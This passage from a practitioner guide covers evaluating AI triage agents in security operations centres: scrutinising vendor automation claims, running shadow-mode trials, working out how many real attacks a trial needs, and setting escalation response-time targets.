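Among the teams in Kohgadai's survey that already run AI, 72% report cutting investigation time by at least a quarter. BetaNews' *87 percent of organizations are turning to AI-powered SOC tools* reports 60% for the same threshold in another survey. Both figures are users' own estimates. Kohgadai also found that 46% of teams that built their own AI tools have scrapped or replaced them. That result helps a company selling a finished product, but it also reflects poorly on the technology.

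The evidence on staff cuts is thin. Prophet writes that mass layoffs have not happened, but as a vendor it has reason to reassure the analysts who will use its product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reports that a lack of skilled staff was still the most common main challenge in the 2026 SANS survey, although only 14% of practitioners named it. SANS Institute writes in its introduction to the survey that most SOCs have not yet worked out what AI means for staffing.

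Employers can cut junior analysts even when skilled people are scarce, and no survey appears to have counted SOC jobs lost because of automation claims. Swimlane says its agents and automation do the daily work of "over 60,000 SOC analysts", but that figure is an estimate of capacity across all its customers, not a count of lost jobs. Much of that work may be work that nobody did before.

### Enforcement against exaggerated claims

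US regulators have acted against companies that overstated what their AI could do. Two cases from 2025 ended in settlements, so no court established the facts.

In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued an order against Presto Automation, a maker of voice systems for drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that its product removed the need for people to take customers' orders. The SEC found that the vast majority of customers' orders needed human intervention. Presto accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings, and paid no penalty.

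The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was 53% accurate in testing on general text, and that the developers had trained the underlying model only on academic writing. Under the settlement, Workado may not make such claims without reliable evidence.

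The closest parallel for claims about automation rates is the case of Nate, a shopping app. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors. Prosecutors alleged that he had claimed automation rates above 90% when the true rate was effectively zero and overseas workers completed the purchases by hand.

None of these companies sold SOC software, but the cases depended on facts that a SOC buyer can ask about, such as how much work people still did and what data supported an accuracy figure. A buyer misled by a vendor would be unwise to rely on a regulator, because enforcement comes late and may bring the customer no money. Written answers that form part of the contract protect the buyer more directly.

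### Questions to put in writing

If a vendor cannot say how many alerts about real attacks its agent closed, it has not measured the agent's false-negative rate, and the SOC will have to measure it before giving the agent authority to close alerts. The questions below cover this and the other gaps in the published claims.

1. Which alert classes does the percentage cover, and what share of our alerts would they make up?
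2. Does it count individual alerts, grouped cases or the agent's decisions?
3. What had the agent done when you counted an alert as automated, and did a person check the result?
4. How many separate attacks did the test include, of what kinds, and how many did the agent close?
5. What share of the alerts in the test came from attacks?
6. Who decided which verdicts were correct, had they already seen the agent's verdict, and did the agent learn from the same people's decisions?
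7. What happens to alerts that the agent neither closes as harmless nor escalates?
8. Did you time analysts before and after, including the time they spend checking the agent, or did you multiply alerts by an estimate?
9. Who chose the customers and dates, who paid for the test, and which results did you leave out?
10. Which version of the agent and its language model produced the figures, and will you repeat the test when either changes?

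## Trying an agent in shadow mode before giving it authority

Shadow mode lets a SOC begin to measure an agent's false-negative rate on the SOC's own alerts before anything depends on the agent's verdicts. The SOC first chooses alert classes, runs the agent alongside its analysts, resolves the cases where they disagree, and measures the results for each class. It then grants authority one class at a time, having decided in advance what would make it withdraw that authority.

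### Choosing the alert classes

UnderDefense's *The Complete AI SOC Implementation Guide* (2026) advises starting with two or three common, simple uses, such as triaging failed logins and reported phishing. It also advises recording the team's response times, false-positive rate and workload beforehand, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the agent improved anything.

Besides high volume, a class of alerts needs real attacks or a practical way to stage them, because harmless alerts can't show whether an agent misses attacks. Phishing is easy to stage, but data theft by a trusted employee is much harder.

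Classes should be defined by facts known before the investigation, such as the detection rule and the type of account. With a class called "low-risk logins", the agent would in effect decide for itself which alerts it may close. Classes should also be narrow. If administrators account for 1% of the alerts in a login class, an agent could get all of those wrong and still score 99%.

### Running the agent out of the analysts' sight

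The agent receives each alert when the analysts do and has access to the same logs. The system stores the agent's verdict, its searches and the time in a place the analysts can't open. The agent must not be able to read the analysts' tickets either, because it could copy an answer an analyst has just written, such as "false positive".

Some setups sold as shadow mode let analysts see the agent's suggestions. In the shadow phase of UnderDefense's *Deploying an AI SOC* (2026), the agent "watches and suggests while humans still decide". If analysts see those suggestions, the agent is in advisory mode, and their verdicts are no longer independent. Analysts who see a wrong "not malicious" verdict often accept it, as they did in Bono's phishing trial, so their agreement with the agent would rise even if the agent had not improved.

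A trial can only use alerts that somebody investigates properly. A team that skims most of its queue should pick a random sample of alerts from the class, investigate those in full and compare the agent's verdicts with its own.

### Settling disagreements, and checking some agreements

When the agent and an analyst reach different verdicts, either could be wrong. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that drafted ticket reports in a working SOC. Its verdict matched the analyst's on 72 tickets and conflicted outright on seven, all of which the companion had marked "malicious" in its draft and the analyst closed as benign. The companion was clearly wrong on only one of the seven, where it had misread a documentation link in the alert. The other six were judgement calls, and the analysts closed some of them because a security control had already dropped the traffic.

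Because of those judgement calls, a SOC needs a written definition of a real attack before the trial starts. If blocked attempts count as attacks for the agent but not for the analysts, the trial will measure the difference between the two definitions.

A second reviewer, preferably a senior analyst, should then decide each disputed case without knowing which verdict came from the agent. The reviewer should check the evidence as well as the verdict, because the companion once named a suspicious subdomain that was not in the alert or any search result.

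The reviewer has to check a sample of the cases where the agent and the analyst agreed, as well as the disagreements. Both can be wrong about the same case, so reviewing only the disagreements cannot give a valid error rate. The FDA, the US agency that regulates medical tests, gives the same warning in its statistical guidance on judging a new test against an imperfect one. The check has to use a method reliable enough to establish the truth, which for a SOC might mean phoning the machine's owner or examining the disk.

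The FDA also objects to discarding unclear results. If an agent returns "undetermined" on some alerts, the SOC can calculate the agent's results twice, once counting those alerts as escalated and once counting them as closed. The second calculation applies if nobody reads undetermined alerts.

### The 90% agreement gate

A common rule for ending shadow mode is that the agent must agree with analysts more than 90% of the time over 30 to 60 days. Prasetya's *Agentic SOC in 2026* repeats this rule and credits UnderDefense. The UnderDefense guide says its maturity framework draws on published standards and patterns from hundreds of customer environments, but it gives no data or calculation to support the 90% or the 30 to 60 days. It also claims that the company's own product takes customers past this stage "within the first weeks of onboarding", which leaves little room for a 60-day trial.

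Prasetya improves the rule by applying it to each alert class separately, since an agent might reach 98% on one class and 60% on another. But agreement is still the wrong thing to measure, as the ALERT-BENCH results of Tsegai and colleagues show. Direct-Prompt, the best of their five simpler methods, gave the right verdict on about 1,155 of 1,247 alerts, or 92.6%. If the analysts it was compared with had made no mistakes, it would have passed the gate even though it closed 91 of the 225 attack alerts. When attacks are as rare as in the running example, an agent that closes every alert would also pass.

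The gate also allows too many false alarms. At 90% agreement, the agent and the analysts in the running example could disagree on 1,000 alerts a day. If most of those were harmless alerts that the agent marked for escalation, it would still pass the gate and then send analysts about five times as many alerts as they can review.

Judging an agent by its agreement with analysts also favours one that shares their mistakes. Suppose analysts recognise 80 of 100 attacks. An agent that has learned to imitate them catches the same 80, so it appears to miss nothing when measured against their verdicts. A better agent catches 76 of those 80 and 19 of the 20 that the analysts missed, for a total of 95. Measured the same way, it appears to miss 5% of attacks and raise 19 false alarms. Only the second review can show that it is the better agent.

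A trial of 30 to 60 days is useful because a month usually covers the payroll run, a round of software updates and other regular events that cause harmless alerts. But the trial's length doesn't determine how many attacks it will include.

### How many attacks a trial needs

Suppose an agent misses a share *m* of attacks, and whether it misses one attack does not affect whether it misses another. The chance that it catches all of *n* attacks is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The largest miss rate still compatible with a perfect result, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

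(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *m*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *m*, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, so

*m* ≈ 3 / *n*

An agent that catches all 30 attacks in a month may therefore have a miss rate near 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attacks without a miss. With one miss, the limit rises to about 4.7 / *n*, so the trial needs roughly 475 attacks to support the same claim. The table uses exact values and adds the waiting time at two rates: one attack a day, as in the running example, and three attacks with alerts in 578 days, as at the Illinois centre.

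| Real attacks | Highest plausible miss rate, no misses | Highest plausible miss rate, one miss | Wait in the running example | Wait at the Illinois rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% | 4 days | 2 years |
| 30 | 10% | 15% | 1 month | 16 years |
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 3 months | 53 years |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 10 months | 158 years |

The first row matches a published prototype. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, tested a small triage agent on six synthetic alerts. It classified all six correctly, while a set of fixed rules caught 75% of the attacks, so four of the alerts must have been attacks and the rules missed one. Lazer and colleagues conclude that such agents can reduce missed detections. However, the agent caught only one more attack than the rules did, and an agent that misses half of all attacks could also have caught all four.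 The test does show that the design is feasible, which was the purpose of the prototype.

Testing each class separately makes the shortage worse. If the 30 attacks in a month are spread evenly over ten classes, each class has three, and an agent that catches all three could still have a miss rate of up to 63%. The attacks must also differ from one another. Three hundred copies of one phishing email count as one attack, as do the hundreds of alerts that one intrusion can raise.

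A SOC should decide how many attacks the trial will cover before it begins. If the SOC extends an unsuccessful trial until the figures look good, it will sometimes pass a bad agent by luck. If the vendor fixes the agent after a miss, the SOC has to restart the count, because the earlier attacks tested a different version.

Reviewing agreed closures does not solve the shortage. In 30 days, the agent in the running example closes 294,000 alerts. If a reviewer checks 3,000 of them at random and finds no attack, then by the same formula up to 0.1% of all the closures could still be attacks. That is 294 attacks, about ten times as many as the SOC faces in a month, so an agent that missed every attack could still produce this result. The review is useful for finding repeated mistakes, such as a kind of harmless-looking login that both the agent and the analysts always misjudge.

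### Replayed incidents and staged attacks

Since live attacks are rare, a SOC has to supply most of the test cases itself. It can replay the logs of past incidents or stage attacks on its own network.

#### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, the agent receives an old alert and investigates it in a separate copy of the logs. ALERT-BENCH is a good model for this set-up. Tsegai and colleagues kept the logs' original order, times and machine names, limited every search to the recorded logs, and stored the correct answers where the agent could not reach them.

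Prasetya suggests building the test from old tickets with known verdicts. This is practical for harmless alerts, but a ticket's verdict is only an analyst's opinion, and any mistake in it would carry over into the test. Cases confirmed by forensic work or by the system's owner are safer.

Answers can leak into a replay in several ways. The old ticket may contain the conclusion. A reputation service may now list an address as malicious that nobody knew about on the day of the attack. The language model's training data may include accounts or public recordings of a well-known incident.

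The choice of alerts can also leak the correct answers. In the ALERT-BENCH sample, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules for web-server errors, and those rules raised no harmless alerts. A program that escalated every alert from these two rules and closed everything else would have caught 220 attack alerts with no false alarms, compared with the 218 that AIDA caught. Nothing suggests that AIDA used this shortcut, but the sample cannot rule it out. Before trusting a replay, a SOC should check how well such a simple program would do on the same alerts.

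The harmless alerts in the sample also lacked variety. Three rules, for mail logins, generic network events and encrypted connections, produced 981 of the 1,022. The FDA describes the equivalent problem in medicine, where studies that include only very healthy and very sick people make a diagnostic test look better than it is. A fair replay needs attacks that look routine and harmless alerts that look dangerous, such as those a real network gets from backups, forgotten test scanners and administrators who work at odd hours.

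Past incidents include only attacks that somebody discovered, and careful selection can't close that gap. An agent may score well on all of them and still miss the kind of attack that the SOC has always missed.

#### Staging attacks

In a staged attack, a test team carries out the steps of a real intrusion without causing the damage. UnderDefense's deployment guide describes simulating ransomware behaviour on a customer's network before the service goes live. This tests more than a replay does, because the activity has to appear in the logs and a rule has to raise an alert before the agent can judge it. If no alert appears, the SOC has found a detection gap, which it should record separately from the agent's misses.

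The test team should use some techniques that the people who configured the agent did not know about in advance. It should keep the test out of any calendar the agent can read, because an agent that found the entry would be right to close the alert. One person outside the trial must know about the test so that nobody shuts down a server in response.

Staged attacks are still easier to recognise than many real ones. Testers tend to use well-known tools that leave familiar traces, and they finish in an afternoon, while a patient intruder may wait weeks between steps.

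An agent's verdict on the same case can also vary from one run to the next. UnderDefense advises running each test case five to 15 times, since a single success may be luck. If an agent wrongly closes a particular attack in 10% of runs, it has a 90% chance of passing one run, a 59% chance of passing five in a row and a 21% chance of passing 15 in a row. Repetition therefore exposes most unstable verdicts, though not all. It does not increase the sample size, which is the number of different attacks tested.

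Results from live, replayed and staged attacks should be reported in separate rows. Sixty successes on staged phishing emails are good evidence about emails of that kind, but adding them to 12 live successes would wrongly suggest 72 successes against real attacks. The FDA gives similar advice for studies that include extra patients with a rare disease.

### Granting authority and deciding what would end it

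UnderDefense would give an agent more authority based on its measured false-positive performance, with a human administrator approving each step. The human approval is sensible, but the criterion is incomplete because it leaves out missed attacks. The decision should depend first on how many attacks the agent misses, and then on whether analysts can handle the alerts it escalates.

*L0–L4 Automation Maturity*, documentation for the open-source SOC platform AiSOC, requires a SOC to have a tested way to reverse each type of action and to have reviewed the log of the agent's earlier decisions before the agent may block addresses or reset passwords by itself. The platform records each request, the person or agent that made it, and the reason it was allowed or stopped. AiSOC doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, so each SOC has to set its own.

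Close review should continue after the agent is given authority. According to PCQuest's paraphrase of Aaron Bugal of Sophos, the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing an autonomous system's decisions. The magazine doesn't explain how those numbers were chosen. In the running example, with one attack a day, correctly reviewing every closure and finding no misses would support a miss rate below 3.3% after 90 days or 1.7% after 180. But reviewing 9,800 closures a day would cancel the benefit of the agent, and the Illinois centre would on average face fewer than one attack in 180 days. Bugal's advice is more useful as a schedule for heavy sampling that gradually declines than as proof that the agent is safe.

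The SOC should write down what would withdraw the authority before it grants it. After months of saved work, a team has every reason to explain away a bad sign. One missed attack need not mean that the agent has got worse, since even a 1% miss rate produces a miss about every 100 days in the running example. It is still reason enough to return the class to advisory mode until somebody has found the cause. A sudden fall in escalations deserves the same response, because the agent may have lost a log source. (Withdrawing authority in an emergency needs its own controls.)

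### When to repeat the trial

A trial result applies to one version of the agent with one set of logs. A new language model requires a retest even if the vendor changed nothing else. AIDA, for example, caught most attacks with one small model and few with another. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* notes that newer models may need less elaborate instructions and supporting software, so a set-up tuned for the old model may no longer suit its replacement. Changes to the instructions, the search tools or the agent's memory also require a retest. The contract should require the vendor to announce all these changes and keep the old version available.

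The old version can keep its authority while the new one runs in shadow mode. Both should go through the same replayed and staged attacks, and every attack that only the new version misses needs an explanation. *The Maturity Matrix*, a scale for AI use in security teams, describes the mature form of this practice as continuous tests that a new version must pass before release, including attempts to manipulate the model. Some test cases should stay unused until these release tests, because a vendor that has seen them all can tune the agent to pass.

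Changes in the logs can do as much harm as changes in the model. If an update renames a field, the agent's searches may return nothing, which the agents in ALERT-BENCH often treated as proof that an alert was harmless. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, written from the viewpoint of the vendor Exaforce, recommends asking how reliable an agent's answers are when a data source disappears, and whether it pauses or continues. A SOC can test this by repeating the replay with each source switched off in turn.

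After a smaller change, only the alert classes it affects need a retest. A new mail filter, for example, affects phishing alerts but probably not alerts about database logins. A new detection rule produces alerts that were not in the trial, so analysts should keep handling those until the agent has been tested on them.

### A promotion record

The record below shows how a SOC might document its decision for one class, the 1,500 phishing reports a day in the running example. All the results are invented.

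| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert class | Emails that staff report as phishing |
| Authority requested | Close harmless reports; no permission to lock accounts or change detection rules |
| Version tested | Agent 4.2 with a fixed model version; mail logs, web logs and link scanner |
| Conditions set before the trial | No missed live attack; highest plausible miss rate of 5% on staged attacks; an explanation for every miss |
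| Shadow trial | 60 days, 90,000 reports, verdicts hidden from analysts |
| Agreement with analysts | 88,596 of 90,000 (98.4%); not a condition |
| Second review | All 1,404 disagreements and 2,000 agreed closures; found two attacks that analysts had closed and none that the agent had closed |
| Live attacks escalated | 12 of 12; miss rate could be as high as 22% |
| Replayed attacks escalated | 39 of 40; miss rate could be as high as 11%; the missed email hid its link in a QR code |
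| Staged attacks escalated | 60 of 60, in all ten runs of each; miss rate could be as high as 5% |
| False alarms | 1,788, or about 30 a day |
| Test with missing logs | Agent escalated every attack with the link scanner off, but closed three of 20 with the mail logs off |
| Decision | Agent may close harmless reports while the mail logs are working; reports with QR codes and all reports from the finance department stay with analysts |
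| Review after promotion | Analysts check 100 random closures a day for 90 days, then 30 a day |
| Return to advisory mode | One confirmed attack among the closures, fewer than 10 or more than 60 escalations on two consecutive days, or any loss of mail logs |
| Retest | New model version, changed instructions or tools, or a new mail-log format; otherwise after six months |
| Approved by | SOC manager and head of information security; the vendor supplied data but had no vote |

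## Setting the time target for escalated critical alerts

When a SOC lets an agent close some alerts, those the agent escalates still wait for a person. The wait matters most for critical alerts, those in the highest severity class, because delay could seriously harm the organisation. An escalation target is the time within which a stated share of escalated alerts must get a stated human response. Contracts usually call it a service level. "30 minutes for critical alerts" is only part of a target because it leaves out the share, the response and when the 30 minutes begin.

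### Seven times to record

Suppose an attacker logs in with a stolen password at two in the morning.

| Time | Event | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | First malicious activity | The attacker logs in |
| 02:06 | Alert | A detection tool flags the login |
| 02:08 | Agent's verdict | The agent rates the alert critical and escalates it |
| 02:09 | Notice | The on-call analyst's phone rings |
| 02:31 | Acknowledgement | The analyst taps "accept" |
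| 02:52 | Decision | The analyst decides to disable the account |
| 02:55 | Containment | The account stops working |

The SOC could truthfully report a response time of 22 minutes (notice to acknowledgement), 25 minutes (alert to acknowledgement), 46 minutes (alert to decision) or 55 minutes (first activity to containment). Only the first two meet a 30-minute target.

A clock that starts at the notice leaves out any delay inside the agent. If the agent had a backlog and needed 40 minutes to reach its verdict, the time measured from the notice would still be 22 minutes. Starting at the first malicious activity would come closest to measuring the harm, but nobody knows that time until an investigation reconstructs it, sometimes weeks later. The alert is the earliest event the system can time by itself, so it is the best place to start the clock.

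The analyst's decision is a better end point for the time target than acknowledgement or containment, provided that the SOC defines what counts as a decision. Acknowledgement is unreliable because an analyst can tap "accept" and fall asleep again, and some ticketing systems can acknowledge alerts automatically. Containment can depend on things outside the analyst's control, such as whether a laptop is switched on. A decision might be to contain the attack, to apply a partial precaution while continuing to investigate, or to close the alert with a written reason. Continuing to investigate with no precaution in place should not count.

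If one attack raises many alerts, the clock should start with the first. If each of the 1,101 alerts from the Illinois database attack were timed separately, the latest ones would have response times of only minutes, and the average would be much shorter than the actual response time of 207 minutes.

### The 30-minute rule of thumb

Prasetya advises SOCs to set "a hard escalation SLA (under 30 minutes for critical)", where SLA stands for service level agreement. The figure appears in the last of ten tips, without a source or a calculation, and Prasetya doesn't define when the 30 minutes begin or end. This rule of thumb from one practitioner may be right, but a SOC needs its own reasons for adopting it.

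One possible reason would be that everyone else does the same. Managed detection and response companies, which monitor other organisations' networks, publish time targets in their terms, and at first sight these are close to Prasetya's figure.

eSentire's *Managed Detection and Response ("MDR")* (2022) sets two objectives. An analyst should begin work within 60 minutes of an item's arrival in the queue. If the analyst finds that it needs a response, eSentire opens a "threat case" and should notify the customer within 10 minutes at the highest priority. The analysis between these two steps has no time limit. An alert could wait 55 minutes, take two hours to analyse and reach the customer eight minutes after that, and eSentire would have met both objectives in just over three hours. The notice goes out through a web portal and by email, which may not wake anyone. The objectives also apply only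 in months with at least 20 threat cases. eSentire may have replaced these terms since 2022.

Sophos' *Managed Detection and Response and Managed Detection and Response Plus* sets targets of opening a case within two minutes of receiving a detection and taking an "initial action" within 30 minutes after that. The initial action can be contacting the customer, starting to collect evidence or starting a response. The definition does not require a person to do any of these, so software that began gathering logs in time would meet the target. Sophos states that these targets are not a service level agreement, although its higher tier includes a separate one.

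Sophos' help page *MDR Service Tiers* gives the same 30 minutes as the target for an "initial Response Action". The service description defines a response action broadly enough to include notifying the customer or querying a machine remotely, though a customer could easily read the term as containment.

Arctic Wolf's *CDO Services Solution Terms* (2024) allow one hour to escalate an alert, counted from "discovery by Arctic Wolf", so the time the company takes to discover the problem doesn't count. In a datasheet for what appears to be a different service, Arctic Wolf (2023) advertises that it detects and investigates critical events within five minutes. The two figures measure different steps, so a buyer can't infer from them that one service is faster.

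| Provider | Clock starts | Clock stops | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSentire, first objective | Item enters the queue | Analyst starts work | 60 minutes |
| eSentire, second objective | Analyst's finding becomes a threat case | Customer receives notice | 10 minutes at top priority |
| Sophos | Sophos opens a case | Outreach, evidence collection or response begins | 30 minutes |
| Arctic Wolf | Arctic Wolf discovers the problem | Arctic Wolf escalates the alert | 60 minutes |

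None of these targets limits the time from the alert to a human decision. Prasetya's 30 minutes is ordinary as a target for starting work, but it would be stricter than anything in the table as a target for reaching a decision.

Whether half an hour is enough for a decision depends partly on how long the analysis takes. Khalili (2015), in *Monitoring and Improving Managed Security Services inside a Security Operation Center*, analysed logs of analysts' work in a commercial SOC whose contracts allowed two hours for analysing an alert. Investigations that led to a new incident took just under 18 minutes on average, while those that ended with the alert closed took about five. A 30-minute limit would therefore leave about 12 minutes for everything else, including reaching someone by phone. The investigation should take less time if an agent has already collected the evidence. An analyst can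 also isolate a laptop before finishing the investigation, because isolation is worthwhile even on fairly weak evidence.

### How fast attackers move

A better reason for choosing a target is that it gets a person to the alert before the attacker does serious damage. Three security companies published relevant figures in 2026, but each company measured a different part of an attack.

CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal groups in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from first access to a second system, down from about 48 the year before. The fastest case of this "breakout time" was 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes. A later CrowdStrike report (2026) describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes in the first half of 2026.

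The *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) by Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers more than 750 cases from 2025 and measures the time from first access to confirmed data theft. The median time was two days. The fastest quarter of intrusions took 72 minutes or less, compared with 285 minutes the year before, and 22% took less than an hour. In a simulation, Unit 42 used AI to steal data in 25 minutes.

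Palo Alto Networks' summary, *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), describes 72 minutes as the time in "the fastest cases". That can't be right if more than a fifth of attackers needed less than an hour. The summary's headline claim that attacks are now four times faster is less useful for setting response targets than it seems, because the share of thefts within the first hour rose only from 19% to 22%. Few attacks finish between one hour and five, so a small increase in very fast attacks sharply reduced the time within which the fastest quarter finished. A SOC that needs an hour to contain an attack would have been too late for about one theft in five in either year.

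In *M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, Kutscher (2026) reports that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and a second group taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's malware as part of the break-in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that this pattern appeared in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. The 22-second median therefore doesn't describe most attacks, and it measures the time until the second group gains access, not until it spreads or steals anything.

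The companies disagree about how far AI caused the acceleration. Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike attribute much of it to AI, whereas Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". All three companies sell defences against fast attacks. Their figures come from intrusions they investigated or observed, so they may under-represent attacks that a customer's own staff stopped early. The figures are still the best available guide to how much time a SOC has.

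### Deriving a target

Let *B* be the time from first access to the harm that the SOC wants to prevent, *a* the time from first access to the alert, and *c* the time that containment takes once someone has decided on it. The time *T* from the alert to the decision then has to satisfy

*T* ≤ *B* − *a* − *c*

If the alert comes five minutes after first access and containment takes two minutes, subtracting those seven minutes from each published figure gives the following limits.

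| Harm to prevent | *B* | Longest *T* |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft, in all but the fastest quarter of Unit 42's cases | 72 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Data theft, in all but the fastest 22% | 60 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Spread to a second system, at CrowdStrike's average | 29 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Data theft, in Unit 42's simulated attack | 25 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Data theft, in CrowdStrike's four-minute case | 4 minutes | None |
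| Spread, in CrowdStrike's fastest case | 27 seconds | None |

On these assumptions, a decision within 30 minutes would come in time to prevent about four in five data thefts, but too late to stop a criminal attacker moving at average speed from reaching a second machine. A decision within 15 minutes would also come in time to stop that attacker and the simulated attack, even if the alert came a few minutes later than assumed.

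The spread row is weaker than it looks because 29 minutes is an average. If four attackers took 10 minutes to spread and a fifth took 105, the average would be 29 minutes, but a SOC that took 22 minutes to decide would be too late for four of the five. CrowdStrike's announcement gives no median, so the share of attackers that a 15-minute target would beat is unknown.

Even with an analyst at the screen, the agent needs perhaps a minute to investigate, and the analyst needs three more to read the evidence and decide. With the same detection and containment times, the attack is contained 11 minutes after first access. No target for human response time can stop an attack that does its damage faster than this. The SOC has to make such attacks harder, for example by limiting what one stolen account can reach, or let software contain them before a person responds.

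A late decision still has value, because an attacker who has reached two machines has done less harm than one who has reached 200. If an attack does $20,000 of damage per half-hour, as assumed earlier, deciding in 15 minutes instead of 30 would save $10,000 per attack, unless something else had already contained it. A SOC can compare this saving with the pay of the extra analysts.

### Percentiles, caps and unanswered alerts

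Suppose a SOC answers 19 critical alerts in 10 minutes each and one in six hours. The average is

(19 × 10 + 360) / 20 = 27.5 minutes

This record meets a 30-minute average, although one attacker may have had six hours undisturbed, because many quick responses can offset a disastrously slow one. Buyers should ask how a provider combines its response times, since eSentire's terms, for instance, refer only to a "monthly aggregate".

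A percentile target sets the share of alerts that must get a response in time, such as 95% within 15 minutes. It stops the SOC from improving its score by answering easy alerts in two minutes instead of 10. But a SOC that answers 19 of 20 alerts on time and the last one after six hours still meets the 95% target. The target therefore also needs a cap, a longer limit that applies to every alert, such as 30 minutes, which this SOC would miss.

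A monthly percentage can also hide slow responses at night. Suppose that 10 of the 200 alerts escalated each day in the running example are critical, or 300 a month, and that 60 of these arrive at night. If 12 responses are late, all at night, the SOC meets its target with 96% on time overall, but only 80% are on time at night. The SOC should therefore report nights and weekends separately.

In a SOC with 12 critical alerts a month, a single late response lowers the on-time rate to 92%, so the monthly percentage mostly reflects luck. Listing every late response with its cause and calculating the percentage over a longer period is more informative.

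An average of recorded response times leaves out alerts that nobody answered, and a report on closed tickets leaves out alerts that are still open. Both kinds of alert should count as late once the time limit has passed.

### Attacks that never start the clock

If the agent closes an alert from a real attack, no person receives it, so there is no response time to measure. In the running example, the agent could close the alerts from five attacks while the analysts answered every escalated alert within 15 minutes. The SOC would then report 100% on time with five attackers in its network. Escalating fewer alerts would even improve the figures, because analysts can answer a shorter queue more quickly.

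Rating an alert too low has a similar effect. Under Sophos' terms, the company's severity classification is final, and a case that it raises to high or critical becomes a "Priority Investigation" only at that moment. A SOC that started its clock at the upgrade could leave an alert at medium for five hours, raise it to critical, and record that it responded within ten minutes. For an upgraded alert, the clock should run from the original alert.

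Kutscher recommends treating routine malware alerts as high-priority signs of a second, more serious intrusion, and Mandiant warns that "minor" alerts can become major compromises very quickly. This advice is sound for attacks in which one group hands over to another, but applying it to every alert would take a lot of analyst time. If 300 of the 10,000 daily alerts in the running example were routine malware warnings and all of them became critical, analysts would have 310 critical alerts a day instead of 10 and would soon miss the time target for all of them. For staff laptops, the SOC can save analyst time by letting the agent isolate the machine at once and having an analyst look at it later. It can reserve the critical rating for malware on important systems, or malware that has already connected to an outside machine.

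The response clock doesn't start for many attacks because the organisation doesn't notice them. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, organisations were the first to find evidence of the attack in only 52% of cases. The median time from intrusion to detection was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage and North Korean IT workers. In such cases, a 15-minute target applies only after the attacker has been in the network for weeks or months.

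To address this, the SOC also measures the time from the first malicious activity to the first human decision for every confirmed attack, however it was discovered. If a customer reports an attack nine days after it began, it is recorded as nine days. If there was an alert about the attack, the record should also show who or what closed or downgraded it. These cases will be too few for a percentage, so the SOC should list them individually beside the escalation target.

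### A specimen target

The sample below is for the SOC in the running example, which gets 10 critical alerts a day. A smaller SOC might keep the wording and choose longer times.

1. **Scope.** The target covers every alert that either the detection tool or the agent rates critical, at any hour. Only an analyst may lower the rating, and the alert stays in the statistics.
2. **Clock.** The clock starts with the first alert about the suspected attack. It stops when an analyst records a decision to contain the attack, to apply a partial precaution and continue investigating, or to close the alert for a stated reason. An acknowledgement does not stop it.
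3. **Target.** Analysts decide on 95% of critical alerts within 15 minutes and on all of them within 30. The SOC reports the results monthly, with nights and weekends shown separately. An unanswered alert counts as late.
4. **Agent.** The agent passes the alert to a person by minute 3, even if it has not reached a verdict.
5. **First contact.** At minute 3, the system phones the analyst on duty.
6. **Backup contacts.** If nobody has acknowledged the alert by minute 6, the system phones the on-call analyst through a different telephone provider. At minute 9, it phones the SOC manager. It keeps calling all three until one of them answers.
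7. **No decision.** At minute 15, the agent takes whatever step the SOC has approved in advance for that type of machine, such as isolating a laptop or cutting a server's outgoing connections. The clock continues to run.
8. **Late decisions.** The SOC manager explains in writing, within two working days, every decision that took more than 30 minutes.
9. **Attacks found by other routes.** The monthly report lists every confirmed attack that never became a critical alert, with the time from first malicious activity to first human decision.
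10. **Test.** Once a month, at an unannounced hour outside the working day, someone triggers a harmless critical alert and the SOC records who answered and when.

The backup contacts follow established practice. The SOC in Khalili's study kept an "escalation grid", a file showing whether to inform each customer of each type of incident by phone, by email or in a monthly report. Sophos offers a mode in which it asks for the customer's consent before acting, but may act alone if none of the customer's contacts responds. Item 7 applies the same idea to an agent. It also limits the harm when people miss their part of the time target.

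To estimate how many contacts are enough, suppose each person answers within three minutes 80% of the time. The first two contacts would answer 96% of alerts by minute 9, leaving at least six minutes for the decision. None of the three contacts would answer in time for 0.8% of alerts (0.2³), or two or three of the 300 critical alerts a month. Because 96% is barely above the target, one slow analyst would push the rate below it, so the first contact should be someone who is awake and at work.

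The calculation assumes that the three people fail to answer for unrelated reasons. But they may all be on the same flight, or the attacker may have disabled the company's chat and email. The second call therefore uses a different telephone provider, and the SOC should store the contact list where it remains available if the main network is down.

### Legal reporting deadlines

The law also sets deadlines after a security incident, but these are for reporting to authorities or investors and run for hours or days. The table gives four examples, two from the European Union and two from the United States.

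| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive, Article 23 (EU) | Essential and important entities, such as energy companies and hospitals | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification |
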